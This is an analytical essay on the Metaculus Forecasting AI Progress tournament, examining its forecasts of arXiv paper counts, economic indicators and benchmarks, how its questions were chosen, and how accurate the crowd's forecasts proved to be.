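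arXiv has no class for reinforcement learning, few-shot learning, multi-modal learning, or AI safety and interpretability (the study of why a system gives the answers it does). Metaculus must have counted those papers by searching for words. Such a count depends on which words researchers happen to use. "Few-shot", for example, once mostly described training a system on a handful of examples. After GPT-3, many researchers also used it for putting a few examples into a language model's instructions. The count could therefore rise without any more work on the original problem.

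Authors can also cross-list a paper by adding it to classes besides its main one. A similar question from RAND Forecasting Initiative (2020) counted any paper with at least one of five AI-related labels, so it included cross-listed papers, and it dated revised papers by their original submission. It is unclear whether Metaculus included cross-listed papers, and the choice makes a large difference. arXiv's *Article statistics for 2022* lists 4,635 computer science papers for January 2022, plus 868 cross-listed from other fields, which raise the total by 19% if included.

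Confusion between the two counts seems unlikely to explain the crowd's errors, which grew with the length of the period. Someone who worked out the trend from the larger count, when Metaculus used the smaller one, would have forecast about 19% too high. That matches the crowd's error on language papers for 2021, but the mix-up should produce roughly the same percentage error at every horizon.

The period was usually clear from the title. The exception was the one-year question on multi-modal learning, which Metaculus dated 14 December 2021 to 14 January 2022, a single month. The answer was 248, more than twice the six-month count of 109, so Metaculus evidently counted over a much longer period. The start date should probably have been 14 January 2021, as in the rest of the round.

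### Fifteen overestimates out of 17

The table gives the median of the Metaculus prediction at close, the outcome, and how far the median was above or below the outcome.

| Subject | December 2020 to June 2021 | January 2021 to January 2022 | February 2021 to February 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 4,431 → 3,938 (+13%) | 9,582 → 8,066 (+19%) | 21,083 → 17,199 (+23%) |
| Computer vision | 8,713 → 8,207 (+6%) | 19,667 → 17,249 (+14%) | 44,676 → 37,123 (+20%) |
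| Reinforcement learning | 1,700 → 1,590 (+7%) | 4,015 → 3,375 (+19%) | 8,769 → 7,202 (+22%) |
| Few-shot learning | 746 → 744 (+0%) | 1,834 → 1,671 (+10%) | 4,477 → 4,089 (+9%) |
| Safety and interpretability | 257 → 260 (−1%) | 576 → 560 (+3%) | 1,433 → 1,211 (+18%) |
| Multi-modal learning | 108 → 109 (−1%) | 259 → 248 (+5%) | – |

Only two outcomes were above the median, both in the six-month round and both by about 1%. One of them, the count for safety and interpretability, was below the community prediction of 287 reported by Metaculus, so by that measure the crowd overestimated it too.

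Most of the error came from the three largest subjects, language, vision and reinforcement learning. Only one of their nine outcomes fell in the middle half of the forecast, compared with seven of eight for the other three subjects. The crowd had lower percentage errors on the smaller subjects, and it was also less confident about them. The width of the middle half of its one-year forecast was about 10% of the median for language papers, compared with 21% for safety and 31% for multi-modal learning. Forecasters had long, smooth records for the big subjects, which may have made them too confident that the trend would continue.

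The periods overlap, so the 15 overestimates aren't 15 separate mistakes. One paper can also count towards several subjects, as a paper on few-shot image recognition would.

### The language forecasts

The one-year question on language papers had 42 forecasters. Metaculus gives a community median of 9,585 and a Metaculus prediction of 9,582. Half of the probability in the Metaculus prediction lay between 9,142 and 10,083. The answer, 8,066, was at the 2nd percentile.

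Prieto comments that growth was surprisingly weak compared with previous years and that the crowd had bet on exponential growth, or a similar percentage increase every year. For example, suppose a field produces 100 papers in one year and 145 in the next. A forecaster who expects another 45% rise will predict 210 for the third year. If growth slows to 22%, the actual count will be 177, and the forecast will be 19% too high even though the field is still growing quickly.

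The two-year forecast was 23% too high, and its middle half ran from 19,849 to 22,363, well above the outcome of 17,199. Most of that error came from overestimating 2021. Dividing the two-year median by the crowd's overestimate for 2021 gives about 17,700, only 3% more than the actual count. The crowd also somewhat overestimated growth after 2021. Its medians rose about 17% from the first year to the second, while the actual counts rose about 11%.

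Even the six-month forecast contained much of this error. Two of the six months had passed when that question closed. If researchers posted papers at an even pace and forecasters checked the count so far, the median implies that they overestimated the number of papers in the remaining four months by about 19%. The same calculation gives 23% for the one-year question and 25% for the two-year one, so forecasters expected too many papers a month from the start and overestimated only slightly more over longer periods.

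Prieto suggests that AI may have progressed surprisingly fast on benchmarks while attention to it failed to keep up. The paper counts support this only in that attention grew more slowly than the crowd expected. Assuming steady growth between the one-year and two-year periods, papers on language, vision and reinforcement learning increased by 11% to 13% a year, and papers on few-shot learning by nearly 40%. The two-year period ended eleven weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, too soon to include most of the research that followed.

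### Conference deadlines

Prieto also objects that a count over about six months may depend more on conference schedules than on underlying growth. Many AI researchers post their papers when they submit them to a conference or when the conference accepts them. A period with two large deadlines will therefore have more papers than one with none.

Computer vision shows some sign of this. arXiv's list for *Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition* has 1,628 entries for June 2021, while Metaculus's answer for the year from January 2021 averages about 1,440 a month. June was therefore about 13% above the monthly average, if both figures treat cross-listed papers in the same way. The six-month questions ended on 14 June, so they missed the second half of that month.

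A forecaster could account for regular conference schedules by comparing the period with the same months a year earlier rather than with the previous six months. That doesn't help if a conference moves its deadline by a few weeks, which can shift hundreds of papers into or out of the period.

The objection is a good reason to give the six-month counts little weight, but it can't explain the overall pattern. A full year normally includes each annual conference once, and a two-year period includes it twice, so schedules should affect those counts much less. But the crowd's average error grew with the length of the period, from 4% for six months to 11% for one year and 19% for two. Metaculus could have left out the six-month counts without losing much information about the growth of research.

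### Paper counts still to come

Metaculus users came to expect much slower growth in publications than they had assumed during the tournament. By the autumn of 2024, their forecast on one of the tournament's longer-range questions was about 110,000 language papers between January 2021 and January 2030. The actual count for the first year was 8,066, so reaching that total would require growth of about 10% a year, close to the rate after 2021.

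Other forecasts in this group were less sensible. Metaculus showed a median of 34,800 reinforcement learning papers by the start of 2027 and 49,800 by the start of 2031, both counted from around the start of 2021. Together, these imply that the average would fall from about 5,800 papers a year before 2027 to about 3,750 a year after. Hardly anyone can have expected such a drop. Different people answered the two questions, and some of them had probably not revised their forecasts for years.

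The range for the question on few-shot learning is too low. Metaculus set the upper limit for papers from 2020 through 2026 at 20,000, and by October 2024 the community put 47% of its probability above that. If growth had continued at nearly 40% a year, the total would have reached about 26,000 even without the papers from 2020. A forecaster who expected 21,000 papers and one who expected 60,000 could both only put their probability above the limit.

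### The economic questions

| Question | Date | Median | Middle half of the forecast | Outcome | Percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software and information services (% of US GDP) | Q1 2021 | 3.04 | 2.94 to 3.14 | 3.09 | 64 |
| Software and information services (% of US GDP) | Q3 2021 | 3.17 | 3.05 to 3.29 | 3.22 | 61 |
| Software and information services (% of US GDP) | Q3 2022 | 3.29 | 3.16 to 3.43 | 3.13 | 19 |
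| Technology and communications (% of the S&P 500) | June 2021 | 39.20 | 38.08 to 40.36 | 39.16 | 49 |
| Technology and communications (% of the S&P 500) | January 2022 | 39.17 | 37.67 to 40.69 | 38.35 | 35 |
| Semiconductor output (index) | April 2021 | 199.82 | 197.98 to 201.86 | 198.80 | 35 |
| Change in automation of key professions | January 2022 | 1.75 | −0.45 to 4.46 | 1.31 | 45 |
| IGM technology fund ($) | June 2021 | 387.07 | 363.61 to 411.36 | 392.89 | 59 |
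| IGM technology fund (2019 $) | February 2023 | 460.52 | 391.28 to 537.20 | 280.98 | 4 |
| Alphabet's market value ($ trillion) | February 2023 | 1.84 | 1.54 to 2.20 | 1.05 | 1 |

All seven outcomes for 2021 and January 2022 fell in the middle half of the forecast, and all three for late 2022 and early 2023 fell below it. Most of the crowd's optimism about the economy came from the questions on Alphabet and IGM. The outcomes' average percentile is 37 for all ten questions and 46 without those two, where 50 would mean the crowd leaned neither way.

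Several of these measures are only loosely connected to AI. The S&P 500 is an index of 500 large American companies, weighted by market value. Its communications sector includes Alphabet and Facebook's parent company, but also telephone and entertainment companies, while Amazon belongs to another sector. The Federal Reserve's semiconductor index measures output in the United States, although factories in Taiwan made many of the most advanced AI chips. Software's share of GDP can fall while software companies are growing, if the rest of the economy grows faster in dollar terms.

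### Automation of key professions

Metaculus asked how much the "average degree of automation" would change for key American professions after December 2020. Its figures almost certainly came from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, which has a measure called "degree of automation". People who know an occupation rate how automated it is, from "not at all" to "completely", and O*NET converts the average rating to a scale from 0 to 100. Averaging these scores across a set of professions gives a single number that can be tracked over time.

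The measure records people's impressions of their jobs and does not distinguish AI from older technology such as spreadsheets or factory machinery. O*NET also surveys only some occupations each year, so a change over 13 months depends partly on which occupations got new data. An occupation without a new survey would show no change even if AI had transformed the work.

The crowd's median forecast was 1.75 and the answer was 1.31. The median was 33% too high, but percentage errors are misleading when the answer is close to zero. The error was small compared with the crowd's uncertainty, since the middle half of the forecast ran from −0.45 to 4.46.

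### Alphabet and the technology fund

When the Alphabet question closed in mid-April 2021, the company was worth about $1.46 trillion. Prieto calculates that the median forecast of $1.84 trillion implied growth of roughly 12% a year, which he calls surprisingly bullish. Alphabet was worth about $1.9 trillion at the end of 2021, so the same forecast for that date would have been slightly low.

The recorded answer of 1.05 also seems to be adjusted for inflation, probably to 2019 dollars, which the title doesn't mention. Alphabet's shares closed at about $95 on 14 February 2023, and with roughly 12.8 billion shares the company was worth about $1.2 trillion. American consumer prices had risen by about 18% since 2019, so that was about $1.03 trillion in 2019 dollars. The median was 75% above the recorded answer but only about 50% above the unadjusted market value.

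For IGM, an exchange-traded fund that holds shares in North American technology companies, the title of the two-year question included "in 2019 USD", but the title of the six-month question did not. The two answers, 280.98 and 392.89 respectively, are therefore in different units. Without the inflation adjustment, the two-year answer is about $330, so the fund lost about 16% between the two dates, not the 28% found by comparing the answers directly. Overlooking the adjustment would by itself have made a forecast too high. The median forecast on the two-year question was 64% above the official answer and about 39% above the unadjusted price.

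Even without the adjustment, both forecasts were much too high. The main reason was that share prices fell during 2022, when the Federal Reserve raised its interest rate from near zero to more than 4% to bring down inflation. Higher rates make distant profits less valuable. At a rate of 2%, $100 due in ten years is worth about $82 now, while at 4% it is worth about $68, or 18% less. Share prices can therefore fall even if investors expect the same profits. Higher rates especially affect technology companies, because investors expect much of their profit to come far in the future.

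AI did have some effect on Alphabet's share price, but it lowered the price, whereas an indicator of progress should rise as AI improves. On 8 February 2023, six days before the date in the question, the company lost about $100 billion in market value after a promotion for its chatbot, Bard, included a factual error. Investors were already worried that Microsoft and OpenAI would take business from Google's search engine, so progress at a rival can lower Alphabet's value. The loss was only a small part of the gap between forecast and outcome.

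The two questions also largely overlap, since Alphabet is one of IGM's biggest holdings and both covered the same day. A question on technology's share of the S&P 500 in February 2023 would have removed the effect of a fall in the whole market, though not of a fall that hit technology hardest. Metaculus's two resolved questions of that kind were for June 2021 and January 2022, before most of the decline.

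### No resolved question on AI investment

The ten resolved economic questions covered share prices, sector weights, output and automation, but not investment in AI itself, such as private funding for AI companies or spending by AI laboratories. Prieto's examples of economic indicators for the whole tournament, the market value of technology companies and the weight of information technology in the S&P 500, give no sign of an investment question among the unresolved ones either. The nearest substitute was the question on the largest training run, because a bigger run usually costs more.

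Share prices are a poor substitute for investment figures. Alphabet earned most of its money from advertising, and its market value could fall in a year when it spent more on AI research. Metaculus could have used a more direct measure from Stanford's AI Index, which already published yearly estimates of private investment in AI and whose manager sat on the tournament's advisory board. Those estimates depend on which companies count as AI companies, so Metaculus would have needed to name the edition and exact series in the question, which is no harder than defining a keyword search for papers on AI safety.

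## How the questions were chosen and what they could tell the funder

There appears to be no published list of criteria for choosing the tournament's questions, and no account of the process by any of the question writers. The funder's description of the themes, the launch statements and the names of the advisers give some clues. The rest has to be inferred from the questions.

The four themes (hardware, benchmarks, research trends and economic impact) are listed in Open Philanthropy's description of its Hypermind contract, which doesn't mention who chose them. Good Ventures dates that contract to March 2021, after all three Metaculus rounds had opened, so the funder may simply have been describing questions Metaculus had already written.

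*Launching the Forecasting AI Progress Tournament*, an announcement posted on the forum LessWrong shortly before the first round, gives the tournament's purpose as a "proof of concept" for forecasting key questions about the future of AI. It also repeats the aim of building a map of that future. Almost any set of checkable questions could test whether a crowd can forecast AI at all, but building a map required the organizers to pick the quantities that matter most, and the announcement doesn't say how they did that.

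Four of the six advisers worked on AI safety or policy. Metaculus says that Amanda Askell had studied publication norms and safety via debate, a proposal for supervising AI systems by having them argue against each other, and that Owain Evans and Carroll Wainwright did safety research. Miles Brundage was on OpenAI's policy team. Saurabh Mishra's work was closest to the questions Metaculus asked, because he managed the AI Index, a yearly collection of statistics about AI. Metaculus doesn't say whether the advisers wrote, approved or even saw the questions. The only resolved questions about safety were about numbers of papers, so if the safety researchers did propose questions on their own subject, few were used.

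### What the format required

The needs of a three-round prize contest can explain much of how the questions were chosen. Only parts of this explanation appear in the rules, so what follows is a reconstruction.

All 69 resolved questions that Prieto analysed required numerical answers. This was a choice, since 23 of the 34 resolved questions in the earlier series on the Metaculus subdomain were yes-or-no. Numerical questions collect more information. Asking whether ImageNet accuracy will pass 88% gets one probability from each forecaster, while asking for a distribution gets a probability for every possible threshold.

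Each question also needed an answer that someone could look up. Metaculus promised in the rules to avoid ambiguous resolutions "to the maximum extent possible", and it had about 90 questions to resolve. Published sources such as arXiv, the TOP500 list and government statistics made that manageable.

A question could affect the prizes only if its answer was available before Metaculus paid them, which limited the scored questions to about two years. The answer also had to be uncertain enough to separate good forecasters from bad ones. The organizers couldn't guarantee this in advance, and some benchmark records never moved.

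Finally, the organizers wanted to compare forecasts over different horizons, so most questions had to make sense at several dates. A question about the best score on a given date can be asked again with a later date, but a question about whether a company will release a particular model can't be reused once the model is out. Reusing questions also saved a lot of work for a team that needed three sets of about 30 questions in three months.

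### When transformative AI will arrive

A funder of AI safety work would like to know when to expect transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. The answer would be a year, which is a number, so the question passes the first test, but it fails most of the others.

Forecasters don't agree on what would count as "human-level AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, reports that his colleague Misha Yagudin knows of at least five definitions. No public source could settle whether it had been reached, the way arXiv can settle a question about the number of papers.

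A two-year deadline would also have made the question nearly useless for scoring. Suppose one forecaster had given a 2% chance that transformative AI would arrive by February 2023, and another had given 0.1%. When it didn't arrive, the second forecaster's log score would have been only about 0.03 better, even if 2% had been the better estimate. Sempere makes the same point about disasters. If a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year, it takes 50 years on average to occur, and until then forecasters who say "almost zero" have the better record.

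A question with a deadline of 2050 would distinguish between the forecasters, but they would wait decades for their scores. Sempere adds that prizes stop motivating forecasters if the event would make everyone rich, because the winners would have little use for the money. Without scores, a funder can't easily choose between groups that disagree. For example, Sempere's forecasting group, Samotsvety, expected AI to bring relatively large changes, while the forecasters in a study by the Forecasting Research Institute were more sceptical.

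The tournament's question about the largest training run appears to meet all five requirements, and it bears on the arrival of transformative AI. Suppose a funder believes that transformative AI will need a training run of 10^30 operations. That is about three million times the computation used for GPT-3, or between 21 and 22 doublings. The crowd's two-year forecast implied a doubling about every eight months, and at that rate the largest run would reach 10^30 operations in late 2034. At the 3.5-month rate that OpenAI had found for earlier years, it would get there by the autumn of 2026. The difference matters to a funder deciding whether to pay for doctoral students or for researchers who can start immediately.

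However, the funder in this example has no good reason to be sure of the 10^30 figure. If transformative AI needs a thousand times more computation, a trend of doubling every eight months would reach that level nearly seven years later. None of the resolved questions would have reduced that uncertainty, which is at least as large as the uncertainty about the trend.

### Whether safety research is working

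Funders also have to decide which safety research to support. Sempere suggests some questions closer to this decision: whether specific research agendas will succeed, whether previously funded safety organizations will be funded again, and how Open Philanthropy will later judge its own safety grants.

The tournament's closest measure of safety progress was the number of arXiv papers on safety and interpretability. A funder could use this count to judge how crowded the field was, but not whether any of the papers made AI systems safer. Growth in the count could also partly reflect the funder's own grants, which can pay more researchers to write papers.

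Sempere concedes that his suggestions might be worse as forecasting questions, or at least less suited to Metaculus. Someone would have to judge whether a research agenda had succeeded, so forecasters would be predicting the judge's opinion as well as the research. Renewed funding would be much easier to check, because Open Philanthropy publishes most of its grants. But Open Philanthropy also decides whether to renew them. A forecast of 20% might give it a reason to turn the organization down, and the forecast would then look accurate partly because it had influenced the outcome.

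A partial solution to these problems is to ask forecasters to predict what another group will say later. In early 2021, Metaculus could have asked what its users' median forecast for the arrival of AGI would be in February 2023. The answer would have been a number on a public page, and it could have changed a lot by then. Sempere mentions this approach but warns that it makes questions less direct and creates more work for the organizers. It would also have measured changes in opinion, which can differ from changes in AI. Still, a funder might have learned more from it than from another paper count.

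### The complaint about the first round

A forecasting newsletter reported in December 2020 that commenters on the first round's discussion page didn't find the questions so far very informative or intellectually stimulating. *2020 forecasting in review* describes the same questions as "fairly specific", which helps explain the complaint, since fewer people care about the answers to narrow questions, though such questions are easier to settle.

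If the unscored long-range questions mattered most, as Metaculus suggested to participants, the short-range ones could be dull and still serve their purpose of producing scores and data. For example, a forecast of the ImageNet record in June 2021 has little value in itself, but the size of the crowd's error helps show how far to trust its forecast for 2026.

This reply works better for some questions than for others, because the long-range questions mostly used the same indicators with later dates. Sempere names three tournament questions that he finds poorly connected to decisions: the number of language papers on arXiv, software's share of American GDP, and the price of graphics processors. The first two run to 2030. A grantmaker would probably make the same decisions whether arXiv received 90,000 or 130,000 language papers by then. The long-range question about training compute is more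 useful, because a faster or slower trend could change how urgently a funder acts.

The format doesn't fully excuse the choice of questions either. Open Philanthropy also paid for the questions that Steinhardt commissioned from Hypermind in 2021, which included the best scores on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. These questions met the same requirements as the tournament's. They had numerical answers and public results, the first date was about a year away, and Steinhardt asked about several later years too. But they covered exam subjects and contest mathematics, and AI systems still had a long way to go on both. The blog Planned Obsolescence gives the results for June 2022:

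| Benchmark | Best score when introduced | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 44% | 57% | 68% |
| MATH | about 7% | about 13% | 50% |

From these results, a funder could learn that language models were improving much faster than forecasters expected at tasks that people find hard. The best systems had little room left to improve on SQuAD2.0 or WikiSQL, so those benchmarks were unlikely to produce a similar surprise.

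Leaving out MMLU and MATH was partly excusable. Researchers introduced MMLU in September 2020, three months before the first round opened, and MATH in January 2021, when the tournament was already running. Metaculus may have drafted its questions before either benchmark was well known. New benchmarks also have no history of scores for forecasters to extrapolate from. But both benchmarks were available before the two-year round opened in mid-February 2021.

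### What Open Philanthropy had written about forecasting

The funder knew that precise questions can miss what matters. Luke Muehlhauser, who later handled the Hypermind contract, studied old predictions to find out how well people forecast ten or more years ahead. He couldn't learn much from them, and *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) gives seven reasons why. Most of these reasons suggest a test to apply to the tournament.

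| Problem with past forecasting exercises | Did the tournament avoid it? |
|---|---|
| Forecasts too vague to judge | Mostly, by asking for numbers from stated sources |
| No reliable information to check them against | Partly; sources such as Papers with Code can close before a question is due |
| No stated degree of confidence | Yes, by collecting full probability distributions |
| No baseline for comparison | Yes, though a flat distribution is an easy one to beat |
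| Weak incentives for accuracy | Yes for up to two years, but not for later dates |
| No way to tell what made some forecasts better | No; Metaculus didn't assign forecasters to different methods at random |
| Unclear relevance to the funder's own forecasts | No |

His examples show why the first problem is serious. In 1972, someone predicted that atmospheric carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000, which anyone can check. A 1964 prediction that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988 can't be judged, because it came with no definition of "reliable". The tournament's questions were very good by this standard.

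The last problem in the table is the most awkward for the tournament. According to Muehlhauser, Open Philanthropy's staff make forecasts about their grants as they fill in an internal template. Most of these forecasts are imprecise because the factors that matter most to a grant are nearly impossible to state precisely, or would take too much work to. Staff also write the forecasts quickly and rarely have clear data on how often similar things have happened.

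The tournament's questions were the opposite in almost every way. Metaculus wrote them out in detail, and forecasters could often look up years of past figures. Even excellent results on such questions would therefore be weak evidence that grant investigators can predict whether a research group will do useful work. Muehlhauser expected that, other things being equal, Open Philanthropy's quickly written forecasts would be less accurate than those in Philip Tetlock's studies of expert political judgment, which used carefully prepared questions.

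Muehlhauser thought the ideal way to study long-range forecasting would be to run experiments with many forecasts and several methods, but researchers would then have to wait at least ten years for each result. The tournament did a little of this. Its scored questions were far too short to count as long-range by his definition, and only the few questions that run into early 2031 reach ten years. It is unclear whether his list influenced the design.

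### Whether the results changed anything

No public evidence shows that the tournament changed any of Open Philanthropy's grants. The clearest change of mind on record is Prieto's own. In the discussion below his analysis, he wrote that forecasters had probably learned to expect faster progress on benchmarks, adding that "it has certainly happened to me!" He didn't mention any decision that followed from this, and he says the conclusions in his analysis are his own views rather than Open Philanthropy's.

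He also thanked Muehlhauser, who had worked on the original contracts, for feedback. Muehlhauser therefore probably read the analysis, but that doesn't show that anyone acted on it.

Metaculus made a small, direct use of Prieto's findings. In August 2023 its employee Peter Mühlbacher announced a new question on whether the site's users would keep underestimating progress on AI benchmarks. He told forecasters that if they expected the bias to continue, they should adjust their forecasts on the benchmark questions too. The organizers had hoped to use their dataset in much the same way, although they had planned to train models to do it.

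The *Planned Obsolescence* essay is a useful comparison because its author was a grantmaker trying to find out whether experts had underestimated language models. She used Steinhardt's questions, surveys of AI researchers and the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament on existential risk, but not Forecasting AI Progress, which had finished a few months earlier and had asked about language benchmarks. One essay is limited evidence, but the omission is understandable because the tournament's language questions covered older tests, and its rules on some of them excluded the general-purpose models she was writing about.

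In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt explains that the forecasters' poor results in his contest also led him to start registering his own predictions.

Open Philanthropy may have used the tournament without leaving a public record. For example, a grant investigator could have looked at the forecasts in 2021 when thinking about AI timelines and not mentioned them in a grant description. Staff turnover may also have contributed to the lack of follow-up. Sempere lists the tournament among projects that ended when the main person behind them moved on.

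### What Open Philanthropy funded afterwards

Open Philanthropy went on to spend far more on forecasting. Its *University of Pennsylvania — Forecasting Tournament Planning* (2021) records a $275,000 grant in October 2021, six months after the last round closed. The Forecasting Research Institute later received two grants totalling $10.08 million over three years, according to Open Philanthropy.

Metaculus received three large awards for its platform, all of which Open Philanthropy lists under its forecasting focus area. The $3 million award dates from April 2023, the month Prieto began writing his analysis, so his published findings can't have been the reason for it.

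The $2.75 million award came a year later, when his findings were public. Open Philanthropy's *Metaculus Platform Development 2024* (2024) cites Metaculus's strong track record and says the work should help people make better decisions about AI and biosecurity, among other areas. It doesn't mention the tournament. The track record presumably covers the whole site, where AI questions are a small part, so Open Philanthropy could have made the award with almost any opinion of how the tournament went.

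In 2024 Open Philanthropy also recommended $532,400 for a series of Metaculus tournaments comparing language models' forecasts with people's. The money came from a call for projects that test AI systems on consequential real-world tasks. These tournaments test how well AI can forecast, so the grant is weak evidence of whether the funder found the earlier crowd's forecasts about AI useful. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), which reviews 11 Metaculus analyses, reports that the site's top human forecasters were still beating individual AI systems in May 2026.

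In 2023, the funder commissioned outside researchers to compile a new list of AI questions, and that list is a better clue to what it wanted to know. The list covers subjects that the tournament had barely touched or left out, including regulation, military uses and the consequences of slowing AI down. The researchers thought the Metaculus tournament had only limited success and recommended trying a rival platform, Manifold, next. Metaculus still turned some of the list's questions into a later series called The Future of AI.

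The compilers acknowledged the conflict between importance and precision. They graded each question by importance, then marked the most important ones as suitable for a tournament, for longer research or for a group of forecasters whose answers would never be scored. One top-rated question was how long it will take to go from automating 15% of work to automating 60%, and the compilers doubted that anyone could settle it properly.

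Some of the tournament's subjects remain. The number of machine learning papers on arXiv is in the middle of three grades. The size of the largest training run is in the top grade, but a panel of judges would now estimate it, so the answer would not depend only on the figures that developers choose to publish.

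## How accurate the forecasts were

By June 2023, 69 of the tournament's 111 questions had unambiguous answers, and Prieto used them to test the crowd for bias and accuracy. He found no bias overall, but the crowd expected too little progress on benchmarks and too much growth in computing power and publications. On average its forecasts were only somewhat better than a flat distribution. The evidence that the crowd's bias differed between benchmarks and the other subjects is fairly strong, but the evidence that it underestimated benchmarks is much weaker, because the 69 questions cover only 30 indicators.

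### Testing for bias

For each question, Prieto found the percentile at which the outcome fell in the Metaculus prediction when the question closed. He reversed the percentile on questions where a lower number meant faster progress, so that a high percentile always means more progress than the crowd expected. For example, the best WikiText-103 perplexity in January 2022 was at the 12th percentile of the forecast, so he counted it as the 88th.

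If a crowd's distributions are right, about 10% of outcomes should fall below the 10th percentile, 20% below the 20th, and so on. If the crowd is too pessimistic about progress, outcomes bunch near the top. Prieto checked this with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the actual and expected shares of outcomes below any percentile. In his data, that gap is near the 4th percentile. Twelve of the 69 outcomes (17%) are at or below it, about 13 percentage points more than expected. With 69 questions, the gap would have to be about 16 points to be significant at the 5% level.

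Opposite errors in different subjects can cancel out in a pooled test, and that happened here.

| Category | Questions | Mean percentile | Below the middle half | In the middle half | Above the middle half | Mean log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 32 | 63 | 7 | 10 | 15 | 0.79 |
| Computing power | 10 | 24 | 4 | 6 | 0 | −0.60 |
| Publications | 17 | 23 | 9 | 8 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Economy | 10 | 37 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 1.21 |
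| All | 69 | 44 | 23 | 31 | 15 | 0.70 |

The crowd's uncertainty was about right overall, since 45% of outcomes fell in the middle half of its forecasts, close to the expected 50%. All 15 outcomes above that range were for questions about benchmarks.

Prieto computed a 95% confidence interval for each category's mean percentile. The interval for benchmarks did not overlap with those for computing power or publications, but it overlapped with the interval for the economy by two percentage points. He also ran a regression with benchmarks as the baseline, and the other three categories were all significantly lower (p < 0.01). The economic forecasts were slightly too high on average, but by too little to rule out chance.

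He adds that when the crowd was too optimistic, it was usually far too optimistic, with more outcomes below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. In his data, however, 14 outcomes fell below the 10th percentile and 24 fell between the 10th and the 50th. Fourteen is still twice as many as a well-calibrated crowd would have had, so the crowd was far too optimistic more often than it should have been.

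### What an average log score of 0.7 means

The average log score at close was 0.701 and the median was 0.868. A flat distribution scores zero. Prieto explained in a comment that, with base-2 logarithms, the score is the number of bits of information a forecast adds to a flat distribution. On that reading, the average score means the crowd's curve was typically about 1.6 times as high at the true answer as a flat line. The average for all resolved continuous questions on Metaculus was 2.17, which corresponds to a curve about 4.5 times as high as a flat line.

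About 70% of the forecasts beat the flat distribution. Prieto concludes that Metaculus "narrowly beats chance" and did worse than usual despite the prize money. He suggests the questions may have been harder than most, or forecasters may have put less effort or care into them.

A few questions strongly affect the average. It would be 0.93 without the two forecasts of graphics-processor prices, and 0.34 without the five benchmark questions whose answers lay at the end of the range.

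The comparison with the rest of the site also depends on the ranges that Metaculus set. If Metaculus doubles the width of a range and a forecaster enters the same curve, the flat line is half as high, so her score rises by 1. Part of the gap between 0.701 and 2.17 could therefore come from narrower ranges in the tournament. Finding out how much would require comparing the ranges on the two sets of questions.

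### Mühlbacher's reply

Peter Mühlbacher of Metaculus made two objections in the discussion below Prieto's analysis. One was that beating a flat distribution 70% of the time sounds worse than it is. He gave the example of forecasting the sum of two dice. A flat forecast gives each of the 11 possible totals a 9.1% chance. A perfect forecast gives a lower chance to each of 2, 3, 4, 10, 11 and 12, which together come up a third of the time, so even a perfect forecaster beats the flat forecast on only two rolls out of three.

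The average log score, which is measured relative to a flat distribution, reflects both the forecaster's skill and how predictable the outcomes are. Even a perfect forecaster of the dice in the example would average only about 0.19, well below the crowd's 0.70, because dice are hard to predict.

However, the example of two dice is unusually favourable to this argument because the perfect forecast is fairly flat. Suppose a benchmark ranges from 0 to 100 and a forecaster correctly draws a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8. Her curve is higher than the flat line within about 14 points of the centre, so she beats it 93% of the time. With a narrower but still correct curve, she would beat it even more often. For forecasts like hers, beating the flat line only 70% of the time would be a poor result.

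Prieto agreed that anyone with a better baseline than a flat distribution should use it. He had assumed that a flat distribution, on a linear or logarithmic scale, was the best available for these questions, and he pointed out that Metaculus uses the same baseline for its log score.

Many of the questions had better baselines, such as assuming that a record won't change or that its recent trend will continue. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares both with forecasts from a 2022 contest among 169 subject experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier contests). On the 38 questions with known answers, individual participants beat neither baseline. Their median forecasts may have beaten the assumption of no change, but not the trend. The Metaculus crowd might have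 done no better against such baselines, especially on benchmarks whose records didn't change.

Mühlbacher also objected that comparing the tournament's scores at close with the site average seemed unfair, because many of its questions closed more than a year before they resolved, which is unusual on Metaculus. By Prieto's measure, 32 of the 69 questions did so, although nine of those asked about a date only ten months after they closed. Prieto called this an important caveat if other questions on the site usually resolve much sooner, and he offered to add the site's average delay if Mühlbacher knew it. The version on Open Philanthropy's site still compares the tournament's 0.701 with the site average of 2.17 and doesn't give the average delay.

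Long horizons probably don't explain most of the gap, though the objection is reasonable. The six-month questions closed about four months before their target dates and still averaged 0.80. If long horizons were the main problem, these questions should have scored much closer to 2.17. Even without the very poor graphics-processor forecast, their average would be only 1.19.

Mühlbacher proposed averaging each score over the whole time a question was open, and expected the numbers to change but the overall picture to stay similar. This would mostly change the site's average score. When an ordinary question stays open until shortly before its answer is known, the final forecast is easy to get right, and averaging would give that forecast less weight. The tournament's scored questions were open for only two months, and their answers were still a long way off throughout that time.

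### Longer horizons and larger crowds

Prieto found no relation between the log score and the time from close to resolution, with or without controlling for category. He also found none with the number of forecasters. The averages for each round show the same pattern:

| Round | Questions resolved | Forecasters per question | Mean log score | Median log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum Likelihood (6 months) | 24 | 68 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
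| Hill Climbing (12 months) | 22 | 39 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Deep Learning (24 months) | 23 | 32 | 0.73 | 0.82 |

The data do not rule out a large effect of forecast horizon on accuracy. The 95% interval for the effect of one extra day on the score runs from −0.002 to +0.002. Over the 550 days between a typical six-month question and a typical two-year one, that becomes −1.1 to +1.1. The lower end would be a loss larger than the crowd's average score.

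Comparing forecasts for the same indicator supports Prieto better. The two-year forecast scored higher than the six-month one on seven of the fourteen indicators that have answers for all three rounds, and lower on the other seven.

The distant future still seems to have been harder to predict. Forecasts of paper counts missed by a larger percentage as the period got longer, and forecasters drew wider curves for later dates. The log score rewards forecasters for expressing that uncertainty. If Metaculus also set wider ranges for later dates, the flat distribution would have been easier to beat, raising the two-year scores for a reason unrelated to skill.

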